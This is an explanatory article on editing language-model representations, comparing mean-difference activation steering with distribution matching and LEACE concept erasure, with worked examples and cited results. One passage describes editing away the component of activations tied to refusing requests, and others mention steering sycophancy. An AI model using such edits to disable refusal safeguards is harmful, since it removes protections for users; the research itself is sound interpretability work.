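# Matching Whole Distributions versus Shifting Means When Editing Representations

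## What are the two ways of editing a representation?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers at each of its layers. The list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input, which many papers call an activation or an embedding. Researchers can edit these numbers while the network runs, or before passing them to another program, to change the output without retraining anything. They have done this to make a language model's text less toxic, to keep a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, and to make data from different sources comparable.

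Most edits to a representation start from two sets of examples, one with some property and one without it. The simplest edit shifts the representations of one set so that their average matches the average of the other. A more thorough edit also matches their spread, correlations and overall shape. Averages are easy to estimate, and shifting them is often enough. But two sets with the same average can still differ in these other ways, and the differences can affect what later layers of the network compute.

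### Representations, concepts and groups

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) writes the representation of an input x as emb(x), a point in d-dimensional space. In practice, d is in the hundreds or thousands. For example, *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) studied gender bias in short biographies from the web, reducing each biography's vector from the language model Llama2-7b to 768 numbers.

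A concept is a labelled property of inputs, such as toxic or non-toxic, or male or female, whose trace in the representation someone wants to change or remove. The labels may come from human annotators or from a rule. For example, *DiMaS* (2026), a method for steering models that control robots, forms two groups by measuring a behaviour and splitting the measurements at chosen quantiles.

The representations that share one value of the concept form a cloud of points, called the group distribution. Its mean μ is the centre of the cloud. Its covariance Σ is a d-by-d matrix, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, which measures how they vary together, in the other entries. The mean and covariance determine the cloud's position, spread and orientation, but not other features of its shape, such as the number of clusters.

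Many edits in this field are affine maps, which send x to Wx + b. The matrix W stretches, rotates or flattens the cloud of representations, and the vector b shifts it. If the original mean is μ and the covariance is Σ, the new mean is Wμ + b and the new covariance is WΣWᵀ. An affine map therefore gives good control over the mean and covariance, but it cannot split one cluster into two.

When W is the identity, the edit only adds b. A mean shift is the special case where b is the difference between two group means, so a representation h becomes h + (μ⁺ − μ⁻). In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) describes the most common form of activation steering as such a shift, with a strength factor on the vector, and notes that it pushes every token the same way whether or not the token carries the concept. Adding the same vector to both groups leaves the gap between their means unchanged, so closing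 the gap requires adding the vector only to the source group.

### What a probe can read

Researchers test what a representation contains by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that early probing studies looked for facts about language in a layer's numbers, such as a sentence's length or a word's grammatical category. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, so its boundary between the groups is flat. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can learn a curved boundary. Singh and colleagues trained one with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and it predicted gender from the biographies' representations with 96.8% accuracy.

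Linear probes are popular partly because they are easy to train, easy to compare across layers and, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out, hard to mistake for a large network that solves the task by itself. The same paper warns that an arbitrarily flexible probe may succeed through its own power. This concern matters when studying how a network organises its knowledge, but it matters less when testing whether an edit removed a concept. If a probe of any kind predicts the concept on inputs it never trained on, the information survived the edit.

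A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is absent. But Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which linear probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello scored only 62–75% at telling black stones from white. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", linear probes on the same kind of hidden states scored 99%. The network had encoded the board, but in a form that did not suit the first labels.

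### Three goals

Steering means editing representations so that the model's output shows a chosen value of the concept. Singh and colleagues define a steering function as one that changes the source group's representations and leaves the target group's unchanged. For example, it might move toxic representations towards non-toxic ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) sets a harder standard. It assumes that a concept C and everything else about the input, U, jointly generate the representation, X = f(U, C). Steering should then turn f(u, c) into f(u, c′), which for a biography would mean changing only the gender and keeping the career and prose the same.

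Erasure is meant to make a concept unreadable, without favoring any of its values. This is often the right aim for gender in a profession classifier. Singh and colleagues argue that it can backfire for toxicity, because a language model that no longer separates toxic from harmless text may produce toxic text more often.

A third goal is to move all groups to a common distribution instead of matching the others to one group. According to *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025), Gordaliza and colleagues formalised this in 2019 as a way to "repair" data for fairness. They compute a kind of average of the group distributions, the Wasserstein barycentre, and align each group with it. They weighted the groups by their share of the population, whereas the experiments in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) give every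 group equal weight. The aim in both cases is a model that is insensitive to the protected variable.

These goals overlap. Steering that gives the source group exactly the target's distribution also erases the distinction between them. The research group EleutherAI showed in a blog post that when the labels are available, the linear eraser that changes the points least only shifts each one by an amount that depends on its group. These shifts move every group's mean to the overall mean, whereas mean-shift steering uses the same operation to move the source group's mean to the target's.

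An edit that treats the groups differently requires first assigning each new input to a group, and mistakes in that assignment cause mistakes in the edit. Singh and colleagues used their 128-unit probe to assign groups in the biography experiment. For toxic text, they compared each hidden state's distance to the two group means and edited the states closer to the toxic mean.

### How far can two groups agree?

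The main difficulty with a mean shift is that a probe can still distinguish the groups after their means match. Suppose the representation has one coordinate, with group A = {−1, 1} and group B = {1, 5}. The means are 0 and 3, so a mean shift adds 3 to group A, giving {2, 4}. Both groups now have mean 3, but both points of A lie at distance 1 from 3 and both points of B lie at distance 2, so a probe that computes this distance identifies the group every time.

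A linear probe trained in the usual way, by minimising cross-entropy, would learn to ignore the number. A flat boundary can still be useful, since a threshold at 4.5 sorts three of the four points correctly. Equal means rule out any gain for a linear predictor under a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, but accuracy is not a convex loss.

Matching by rank does better. It sends −1 to 1 and 1 to 5, so the groups coincide and no probe can separate them. The map is x → 2x + 3, a stretch followed by a shift. Matching the mean and variance is enough here because they fully determine two equally common points. Larger groups can have the same mean and variance but different values. For example, the eight numbers −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 have mean 0 and variance 1, as {−1, 1} does, but the two sets have no value in common.

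So there are three levels of agreement to keep apart, each stricter than the one before:

| What the groups share | Predictors that cannot beat a constant guess | Edits that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Linear | Mean shift, LEACE |
| Means and covariances | Linear and quadratic | Gaussian transport, QLEACE |
| Whole distributions | All | Exact transport onto one distribution; any edit that makes the representation independent of the concept |

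LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), equalizes group means, although its formula uses covariances. The method rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. It uses the covariance of the pooled data and the covariance between data and labels to find the edit with the smallest mean squared change, but it never compares the groups' covariances with each other. It applies the same matrix P to both groups, so their covariances Σ_A and Σ_B become PΣ_A Pᵀ and PΣ_B Pᵀ, which in general still differ. LEACE guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant one under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to equal group means. Grouping LEACE with distribution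 matching wrongly implies that it also guarantees that the groups' whole distributions match.

Gaussian transport, also known as mean-and-covariance matching, uses an affine map to give one group the mean and covariance of another. Singh and colleagues derived it as the smallest edit that does this. QLEACE, introduced by Quirke and Belrose (2025) in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, moves every group to a shared mean and covariance. Quirke and Belrose also proved a general rule behind the table's second column. If the groups agree in all moments up to order N (averages of products of up to N coordinates), no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant guess under a convex loss. Matching means is the case N = 1, and matching covariances as well is the case N = 2. Higher values of N give many more conditions between equal covariances and equal distributions.

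When the whole distributions match, the representation is statistically independent of the concept, so no probe, however powerful, can recover the concept from it. Replacing every representation with zero also achieves independence, but it discards all information about the input. Simai and colleagues therefore define the ideal erasure as the representation that keeps the most information about the input among all those independent of the concept.

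The table lists what each edit guarantees, but an edit can do better than its guarantee on some data. If two groups differ only in their means, a mean shift makes their distributions identical. If both groups are Gaussian, matching means and covariances does the same, because a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. Much of the disagreement about the two approaches is over how often trained networks come close to these cases.

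Making the distributions identical is not enough to meet the standard that Simai and colleagues set for steering, which is that each input becomes its true counterpart. In the four-number example, sending −1 to 5 and leaving 1 where it is would also make the groups coincide, and the distributions alone don't determine which pairing is correct.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another at the least total cost, settles the pairing by choosing the cheapest. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, use its standard measure of the gap between distributions P and Q, the Wasserstein distance:

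$$W_2(P,Q)=\left(\inf_{\pi}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y)\right)^{1/2}$$

Here π ranges over all plans for how much of P at each point x goes to each point y of Q. Intuitively, W2 measures the least effort needed to reshape one pile of earth into the other, when moving a grain twice as far takes four times the effort.

On a line, we can find the best plan by sorting both groups and pairing the points by rank. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook by Peyré and Cuturi, gives the resulting formula: the squared distance is the average squared difference between the sorted values. For {−1, 1} and {1, 5}, that is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, while the crossed pairing gives (36 + 0)/2 = 18. The gap between the means accounts for 9 of the 10. The other 1 comes from the difference in spread and remains after the mean shift.

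The Wasserstein barycentre of several groups is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances to them. With equal weights on A and B, it is {0, 3}, the midpoints of the pairs matched by rank. Moving both groups to the barycentre moves each by a mean squared distance of 2.5, whereas steering A all the way onto B moves A by 10 and leaves B unchanged.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, takes a different route. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two points are:

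$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (2023) describes the intuition as comparing average similarity within each distribution with average similarity across the two. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference between P and Q in the average value of any function from a certain class.

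The level of agreement MMD can detect depends on the kernel. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) works through the cases. A linear kernel, the plain inner product, retains only the mean of a distribution, and the quadratic kernel (⟨x, y⟩ + 1)² retains the first two moments. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the shifted group {2, 4} and group B, MMD² is 0 with the linear kernel, 9 with the quadratic kernel, and about 0.45 with the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. These values are on different scales, but only the linear kernel misses the difference. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a small MMD unless they know which kernel was used.

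W2 comes with a plan for where each point should go, but MMD gives only a number, so a method that uses MMD must search for an edit that makes the number small. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this with a Gaussian kernel, searching for a projection that makes the groups indistinguishable. An MMD of exactly zero would imply equal means, but if the search stops at a small value, the means may still differ. The paper therefore also offers a version that first applies LEACE to equalise the means, then searches for a projection to remove the remaining differences.

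## When is adding the mean difference enough?

Adding a difference of means requires the least preparation of any edit. It takes labelled examples, one pass through the network for each, and a subtraction. How well the edit works depends on how the concept changes the group distributions, which parts of the network use the concept, and how far the shift moves each input.

### Building the vector

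A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. To build a mean-difference vector, researchers collect inputs with and without the concept and record each input's activation at a chosen layer and token position. They subtract the average activation without the concept, μ⁻, from the average with it, μ⁺, which gives v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. While the model generates text, they replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. The later layers then run as usual on the edited activation.

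The simplest version, activation addition, uses only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, subtract their activations position by position, and add a multiple of the result to the activations for part of the user's prompt. They choose the layer and the strength by search. For a vector about weddings in GPT-2-XL, the effect was present at the first layer, grew until layer 6 and then declined. Because there is only one pair, the other differences between the two prompts don't average out and remain in the vector.

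Contrastive activation addition uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) write each multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the answer letter that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and once with the other letter. They record the activations at the answer letter, average the differences between the paired prompts, and add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Pairing doesn't change the arithmetic, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but it puts the same questions in both groups, so their content cancels. The letters also cancel if A and B mark the behaviour about equally often. In Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers, and steering worked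 best around layer 13.

Inference-time intervention edits only a layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones, using last-token activations from 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. They then shifted the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their tuned setting, at every generated token. The directions they tried included the probe's weights and the vector from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones, which they call the mass-mean shift.

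### The same-shape assumption

A constant shift turns each input into its true counterpart if the concept adds the same vector δ to every input. In the notation X = f(U, C), this means f(U, C) = g(U) + Cδ. For the shift to also align the group distributions, the two groups must contain the same mix of everything else, U. When both conditions hold, the distributions have the same shape and differ only in location. Contrastive pairs meet the second condition for the questions used to build the vector. A collection of toxic and non-toxic comments may not, because the toxic comments may be about different topics. Even when the shapes agree, the concept may not add the same vector to every input, because matching distributions doesn't determine which points are true counterparts.

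When the groups' distributions have different shapes, a mean shift can even make the groups easier to tell apart. Suppose both groups contain only the values 0 and 2, but 90% of group A is at 0 and 90% of group B is at 2. The best guess of the group from the value is right 90% of the time. The means are 0.2 and 1.8, so a mean shift adds 1.6 to group A and moves its points to 1.6 and 3.6. Group B is still at 0 and 2, so a nonlinear probe can now identify the group every time.

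In its post on the eraser that uses known labels to shift each group, EleutherAI warns that the edit can make the concept easier for neural networks to extract. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted it better than networks trained on the original data.

### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Suppose an edit moves each source representation by a displacement D, which may differ from point to point. The mean squared change splits into two parts:

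$$\mathbb{E}\|D\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}D\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|D-\mathbb{E}D\|^2$$

The last term is the variance of the displacement, which is never negative. Any edit that moves the source mean to the target mean has an average displacement of μ⁺ − μ⁻, so its mean squared displacement is at least ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖². It reaches that minimum only if every point moves by the same vector.

This variance argument proves Proposition 4.1 of Singh and colleagues. The proposition states that, among affine steering functions h ↦ Wh + b that make the two group means equal, adding the mean difference gives the smallest mean squared change to the source representations h. Singh and colleagues prove it with Lagrange multipliers, which give the condition WΣ = Σ, where Σ is the source covariance. If the source group varies in every direction, W must be the identity. Otherwise W can differ from the identity only in directions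 in which the source group does not vary, so every source point still moves by the mean difference. The variance argument is shorter and does not require the map to be affine, so it also shows that no nonlinear map that equalises the means gives a smaller mean squared change.

In the earlier example with A = {−1, 1} and B = {1, 5}, every map x → Wx + 3 moves the mean of A from 0 to 3, and the mean squared distance the points move is 9 + (W − 1)². This is 9 for the pure shift (W = 1). It is 10 both for doubling the spread to match B (W = 2) and for collapsing A onto the point 3 (W = 0). The proposition is therefore a reason to choose the shift only if the goal is equal means and nothing more.

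The same inequality settles when a shift is the optimal transport map. Any plan that carries P onto Q moves the mean by the difference between their means, so it costs at least the square of that difference. If P and Q have the same shape, translation carries one exactly onto the other at this minimum cost. *Computational Optimal Transport* gives the general rule, in which P̄ and Q̄ are the two distributions after centring each at zero:

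$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+W_2^2(\bar P,\bar Q)$$

The second term is zero when the shapes agree, whatever the shape is.

Some papers give a narrower account. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, derive the mean shift from the transport map between two Gaussians by assuming equal standard deviations. Abdullaev and colleagues do much the same in their introduction, where they criticise mean-difference steering for assuming normality and a single cluster. Their abstract correctly states the more general condition, that the two distributions are identical except for their means. Two groups could each have five clusters, and a mean shift would still align them perfectly if the clusters had the same arrangement and sizes in both. Clusters in a model's activations therefore count against mean shifts only if they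 move by different amounts, or change in shape or size, when the concept changes.

### What "worst case" means

The results so far concern how an edit changes the distribution of representations. People who steer a model care more about how later layers respond, and they rarely know which direction those layers read the concept from. In a post on EleutherAI's blog, Nora Belrose, *LEACE*'s first author, gave this uncertainty as a reason to use the mean difference.

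Labels Z for a concept such as truth may be noisy, or the model may rely on a related concept, such as what people commonly believe. Belrose assumes that a linear score η(x) = βᵀx + α, with unknown weights β, captures the model's own concept. The only other assumption is that this score predicts Z with a lower expected loss than any constant does, for a convex loss that never rises as the score moves towards the correct label.

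It follows that β has a positive inner product with the mean difference δ. Suppose it doesn't. Then the average score among inputs with Z = 1 is no higher than among inputs with Z = 0. Because the loss is convex, replacing every input's score with its group's average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both group averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, since that moves each group's score towards its correct label or leaves it in place. This constant predictor therefore does at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption.

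Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with a positive inner product with δ beats a constant after suitable rescaling and with a suitable offset. So adding a positive multiple of δ raises the score for every β that meets the assumption, and no other direction does this. For example, let δ = (1, 0) and suppose the edit adds (1, 0.1) instead. A score with weights c(1, −20) meets the assumption for a suitable scale c > 0 and offset, but the edit changes it by c(1 − 2) = −c, so the score falls.

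"Worst case" thus covers every linear score that beats a constant on the available labels, but not nonlinear predictors of the concept or damage to other concepts. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, because the weights that meet the assumption can be arbitrarily small. If β were known, moving along it would change the score the most for a given length of edit.

A probe's weights are one attempt to estimate β, but Li and colleagues found that steering with them worked less well than steering with the mean difference. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers was 30.5%. Shifting along the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%, and shifting along the mean difference raised it to 42.3%, with the strength tuned separately for each. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one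 that causes truthful text. The result comes from one model and one benchmark, but it fits Belrose's advice for people who don't know β.

### Adding the vector or projecting it out

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, compare adding the vector with removing or resetting an activation's component along the mean difference r = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Suppose this component averages 10 in inputs without the concept and 14 in inputs with it:

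| Edit | Result | Average without the concept | Average with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | 10 | 14 |
| Add the difference | h + r | 14 | 18 |
| Project it out | h − proj(h) | 0 | 0 |
| Set it to the "without" mean | h − proj(h) + proj(μ⁻) | 10 | 10 |
| Set it to the "with" mean | h − proj(h) + proj(μ⁻) + r | 14 | 14 |

Here proj(h) is the component of h along r. Adding the difference moves the first group to the right place, but it pushes inputs that already had the concept further, to 18. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a constant shift can in this way move activations outside the range that occurred in training, which can harm the steering and the model's general performance.

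Projecting out the vector r makes the two means equal, because they differ only along r. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for standardised data this projection is the same edit as LEACE. But the projection sets the component along r to 0, which in the example is far from both groups. Marshall and colleagues object that this treats the origin as a meaningful default, although typical activations often lie far from it. When they projected out the vector for refusing requests in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, the model produced nonsense. It produced coherent text when they instead set the component to that of the "without" mean, a method they call affine concept editing.

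Projecting and setting both give every input the same component along r, so they delete any variation within each group that has nothing to do with the concept. If the groups' distributions have the same shape and each input's group is known, shifting only the source group removes the difference between them and keeps this variation.

One compromise is to add the vector but vary its strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies the strength by a coefficient that shrinks when an activation already points towards the desired behaviour. A second factor weakens the edit for prompts that differ from the examples used to build it, and turns the edit off for prompts that differ from those examples more than any reference prompt does.

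### Choosing the strength

In principle, a strength of 1 moves the source mean onto the target mean. In practice, researchers tune the strength by trial, because they often read the vector at one kind of token and add it at others, and because they care more about the model's output than about the mean at one layer. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers using strengths of −1 and 1 and found that large strengths degraded the text. Turner and colleagues report typical strengths below 15.

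These strengths have no common unit, because the length of the vector and the size of the activations both vary by layer and by model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a 2026 paper on sycophancy, they ranged up to 5,000 in either direction for Google's Gemma but only up to 500 for Alibaba's Qwen, whose activations were smaller at the chosen layer.

Researchers have proposed several units:

- Li and colleagues count standard deviations of a head's activations along the chosen direction.
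- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a fraction of the current activation's length, from 0 to 1.
- *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) divides the size of the edit by the typical size of the residual stream at that layer.
- Rodríguez and colleagues use a number λ from 0 to 1 that blends the original activation with the fully edited one.

For a mean shift, the blend (1 − λ)h + λ(h + v) simplifies to h + λv, which is the ordinary multiplier capped at 1. The other units make edit sizes comparable, but edits of equal size can still have very different effects. For example, moving an activation by a tenth of its length is a large change in a direction where activations hardly vary, but a small one in a direction where they vary a lot.

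Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* why increasing the steering strength α eventually stops helping. They analyse a simplified transformer in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and a linear map turns the steered representation into a score for every next token. For each token, let M be its average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. As α grows, each token's score changes at the rate M, apart from a constant that all tokens share.

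A token's probability rises with α only while its M exceeds the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising α shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so this average also rises and exceeds the M of more and more tokens. The probability of most tokens therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it, so there is a range of α where the concept is prominent and the text is still varied. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest M.

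Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same rise and fall in practical models. In their theory, the position of each peak also depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another.

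## What does LEACE remove, and what does it leave?

Mean-shift steering moves only one group, so someone must first decide which group each new input belongs to. LEACE applies the same affine map to every input, so it needs group labels only to fit the map. Belrose and colleagues derive this map from their proof that linear guardedness is equivalent to equal group means.

### Why equal means defeat linear probes

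Let X be the representation and Z the label, which is 0 or 1 for a concept with two values. Linear guardedness, in which no linear predictor b + wᵀx beats a constant under any convex loss, is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- Every group has the same mean.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every group.

If a share p of the inputs has Z = 1, and the group means are μ₁ and μ₀, then

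$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when the means agree. A linear predictor's average output in a group is b + wᵀ times the group's mean, so equal means also give equal average outputs. The converse holds because each coordinate of X is itself a linear predictor. This last condition is weaker than demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of outputs to be the same in every group.

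Equal means imply guardedness because replacing each input's score with its group's average cannot raise a convex loss, and when the means are equal, the replacement is a constant predictor. Belrose also used this averaging step to defend the mean difference.

The other direction needs only one convex loss, the logistic loss. The best constant predictor gives every input the probability p. Starting from there, with weights w = 0, the slope of the expected loss with respect to w is

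$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$$

If the covariance between the representation and the group label is not zero, a small step along it from the best constant predictor lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats every constant one. Belrose and colleagues use the same argument with cross-entropy for any number of groups. It follows that if no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy, none does under any other convex loss.

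### Whiten, project, unwhiten

After an affine map x → Px + b, the covariance with the label is P Cov(X, Z), whatever b is. The map therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if P Cov(X, Z) = 0.

Many matrices achieve linear guardedness, including the zero matrix. Among older methods, mean projection removes each point's component along the mean difference, and Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL) extends the idea to concepts with more than two values. *LEACE* contains the first proof that both achieve linear guardedness, but neither generally makes the smallest edit.

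LEACE chooses P and b to minimise the mean squared change. Let μ be the mean of all the data, Σ their covariance and Σ_XZ the covariance between data and labels. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives the data variance 1 in every direction and makes their coordinates uncorrelated. This is called whitening. If the data do not vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.
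2. Find the part of the whitened point that lies in the directions correlated with the label, which are the column space of WΣ_XZ.
3. Undo the whitening for that part and subtract it from the original point.

In one line, with Π for the orthogonal projection onto those directions and W⁺ for the pseudoinverse of W:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W(x-\mu)$$

Whitening makes the minimisation easy. We can rotate the whitened coordinates so that only the first few covary with the label. Apart from its mean, each original coordinate of X is a weighted sum of these uncorrelated variables, both before and after the edit. The mean squared difference between two such sums is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Guardedness requires zero weight on the variables that covary with the label and leaves the other weights free. LEACE therefore makes the smallest change by keeping the other weights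 as they were.

Because this argument treats each coordinate separately, the same edit is optimal no matter how errors in different directions are weighted. It is also quick to compute, since it requires only means and covariances. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, timed LEACE on four datasets, with 128 numbers per input and up to 56,140 training inputs. LEACE took a few hundredths of a second, while RLACE, which searches for a projection by training against a linear probe, took between 39 and 209 seconds.

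### The two-valued case

For a concept with two values, Cov(X, Z) is a single vector u, parallel to the difference between the group means. When Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

$$x'=x-u\,\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u}$$

LEACE moves every point along the mean difference u, by an amount that depends on the point's position along a different direction, Σ⁻¹u. This second direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule for separating two groups, which gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot. The number uᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is also the best least-squares linear prediction of Z, measured from Z's average. LEACE therefore estimates the concept linearly, then subtracts the part of the representation that varies with the estimate.

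A four-point example from *LEACE*, here with its axes swapped, shows why this beats an orthogonal projection. The four points are equally likely:

| Group | Original point | After LEACE | After orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so u lies along the first axis. The overall mean is zero, and the covariance and its inverse are

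$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The discriminant Σ⁻¹u is proportional to (1, −1), so LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. The orthogonal projection sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2.

Both edits discard the original first coordinate. The projection replaces it with zero, while LEACE replaces it with the part that the second coordinate, which is uncorrelated with the group, can predict. In this example, both edits also make the two groups identical, because the groups already had the same shape.

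### When the label of each input is known

If the labels are available whenever the edit is applied, a smaller edit is possible. Oracle LEACE regresses X on the true label and keeps the residual, plus a constant that preserves the overall mean:

$$x'=x-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(z-\mathbb{E}[Z])$$

Here Σ_ZZ is the covariance of the labels. With two groups, the edit adds μ − μ₁ to every point of one group and μ − μ₀ to every point of the other. Ordinary LEACE has the same form, except that it regresses X on the linear prediction of the label.

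The worse the linear prediction of the label, the more oracle LEACE reduces the size of the edit compared with ordinary LEACE. For a two-valued concept, the mean squared change is ‖u‖² divided by the variance of the label for oracle LEACE, and by the variance of the prediction for ordinary LEACE. If a linear predictor explains a quarter of the label's variance, ordinary LEACE makes a mean squared change four times as large as oracle LEACE does. In the four-point example, x₁ − x₂ identifies the group perfectly, so the two edits are the same.

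Oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit than ordinary LEACE, but it uses the concept label as well as x, and can write that label into the representation. This happened in the earlier example with values 0 and 2, where a shift that equalised the means let a nonlinear probe identify the group every time. Ordinary LEACE computes its output from x alone, so it cannot add information about the concept, and the best possible probe cannot do better on the output than on x.

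### When projection and LEACE coincide

The two-valued formula shows why projecting out the mean difference is the same edit as LEACE for standardised data, as Gaintseva and colleagues proved. Such data have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, so μ and Σ⁻¹ drop out:

$$x'=x-u\,\frac{u^{\top}x}{u^{\top}u}$$

Standardised data are sufficient for this but not necessary. For data with mean zero, the two edits agree whenever u is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that the groups differ along one of the principal axes of the data. Otherwise the projection still equalises the means, but its mean squared change is larger by the factor

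$$\frac{(u^{\top}\Sigma u)(u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u)}{\|u\|^4}$$

which equals 2 in the four-point example.

Subtracting twice as much reverses the sign of the covariance with the label, so the two group means swap. Gaintseva and colleagues call this edit LEACE-Switch. They estimated Σ once per model from 50,000 samples, and the covariance with each concept from 1,000. Because the edits are affine, they can be merged into the preceding layer's weights, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

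### Erasing part of speech from every layer

*LEACE* reports a test on gender in biographies, where erasing gender only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting professions. It also reports experiments on how much language models depend on part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. These experiments assume that if erasing a concept from a model's layers hurts its predictions, the model was using the concept.

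Earlier experiments of this kind used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out its direction and repeats. On BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech. The choice of method also changed where erasure did the most harm, which was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE.

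The number of rounds INLP needs also doesn't reliably measure how many directions encode a concept. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) constructed Gaussian data in which removing one direction erases the concept. An invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information, raised INLP's count from one round to two. By contrast, changing coordinates, applying LEACE and changing back gives the same result as applying LEACE directly.

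Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the inputs of all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might fail when used together. So they fitted LEACE at the first layer, applied it, ran the next layer on the edited activations, fitted LEACE there, and so on. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and about as many to test them. An automatic tagger supplied the labels.

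They ran two controls. In one, they projected out a random subspace with as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace, to check whether removing that many random directions would do similar harm. In the other, they replaced LEACE with SAL. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring the context.

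| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
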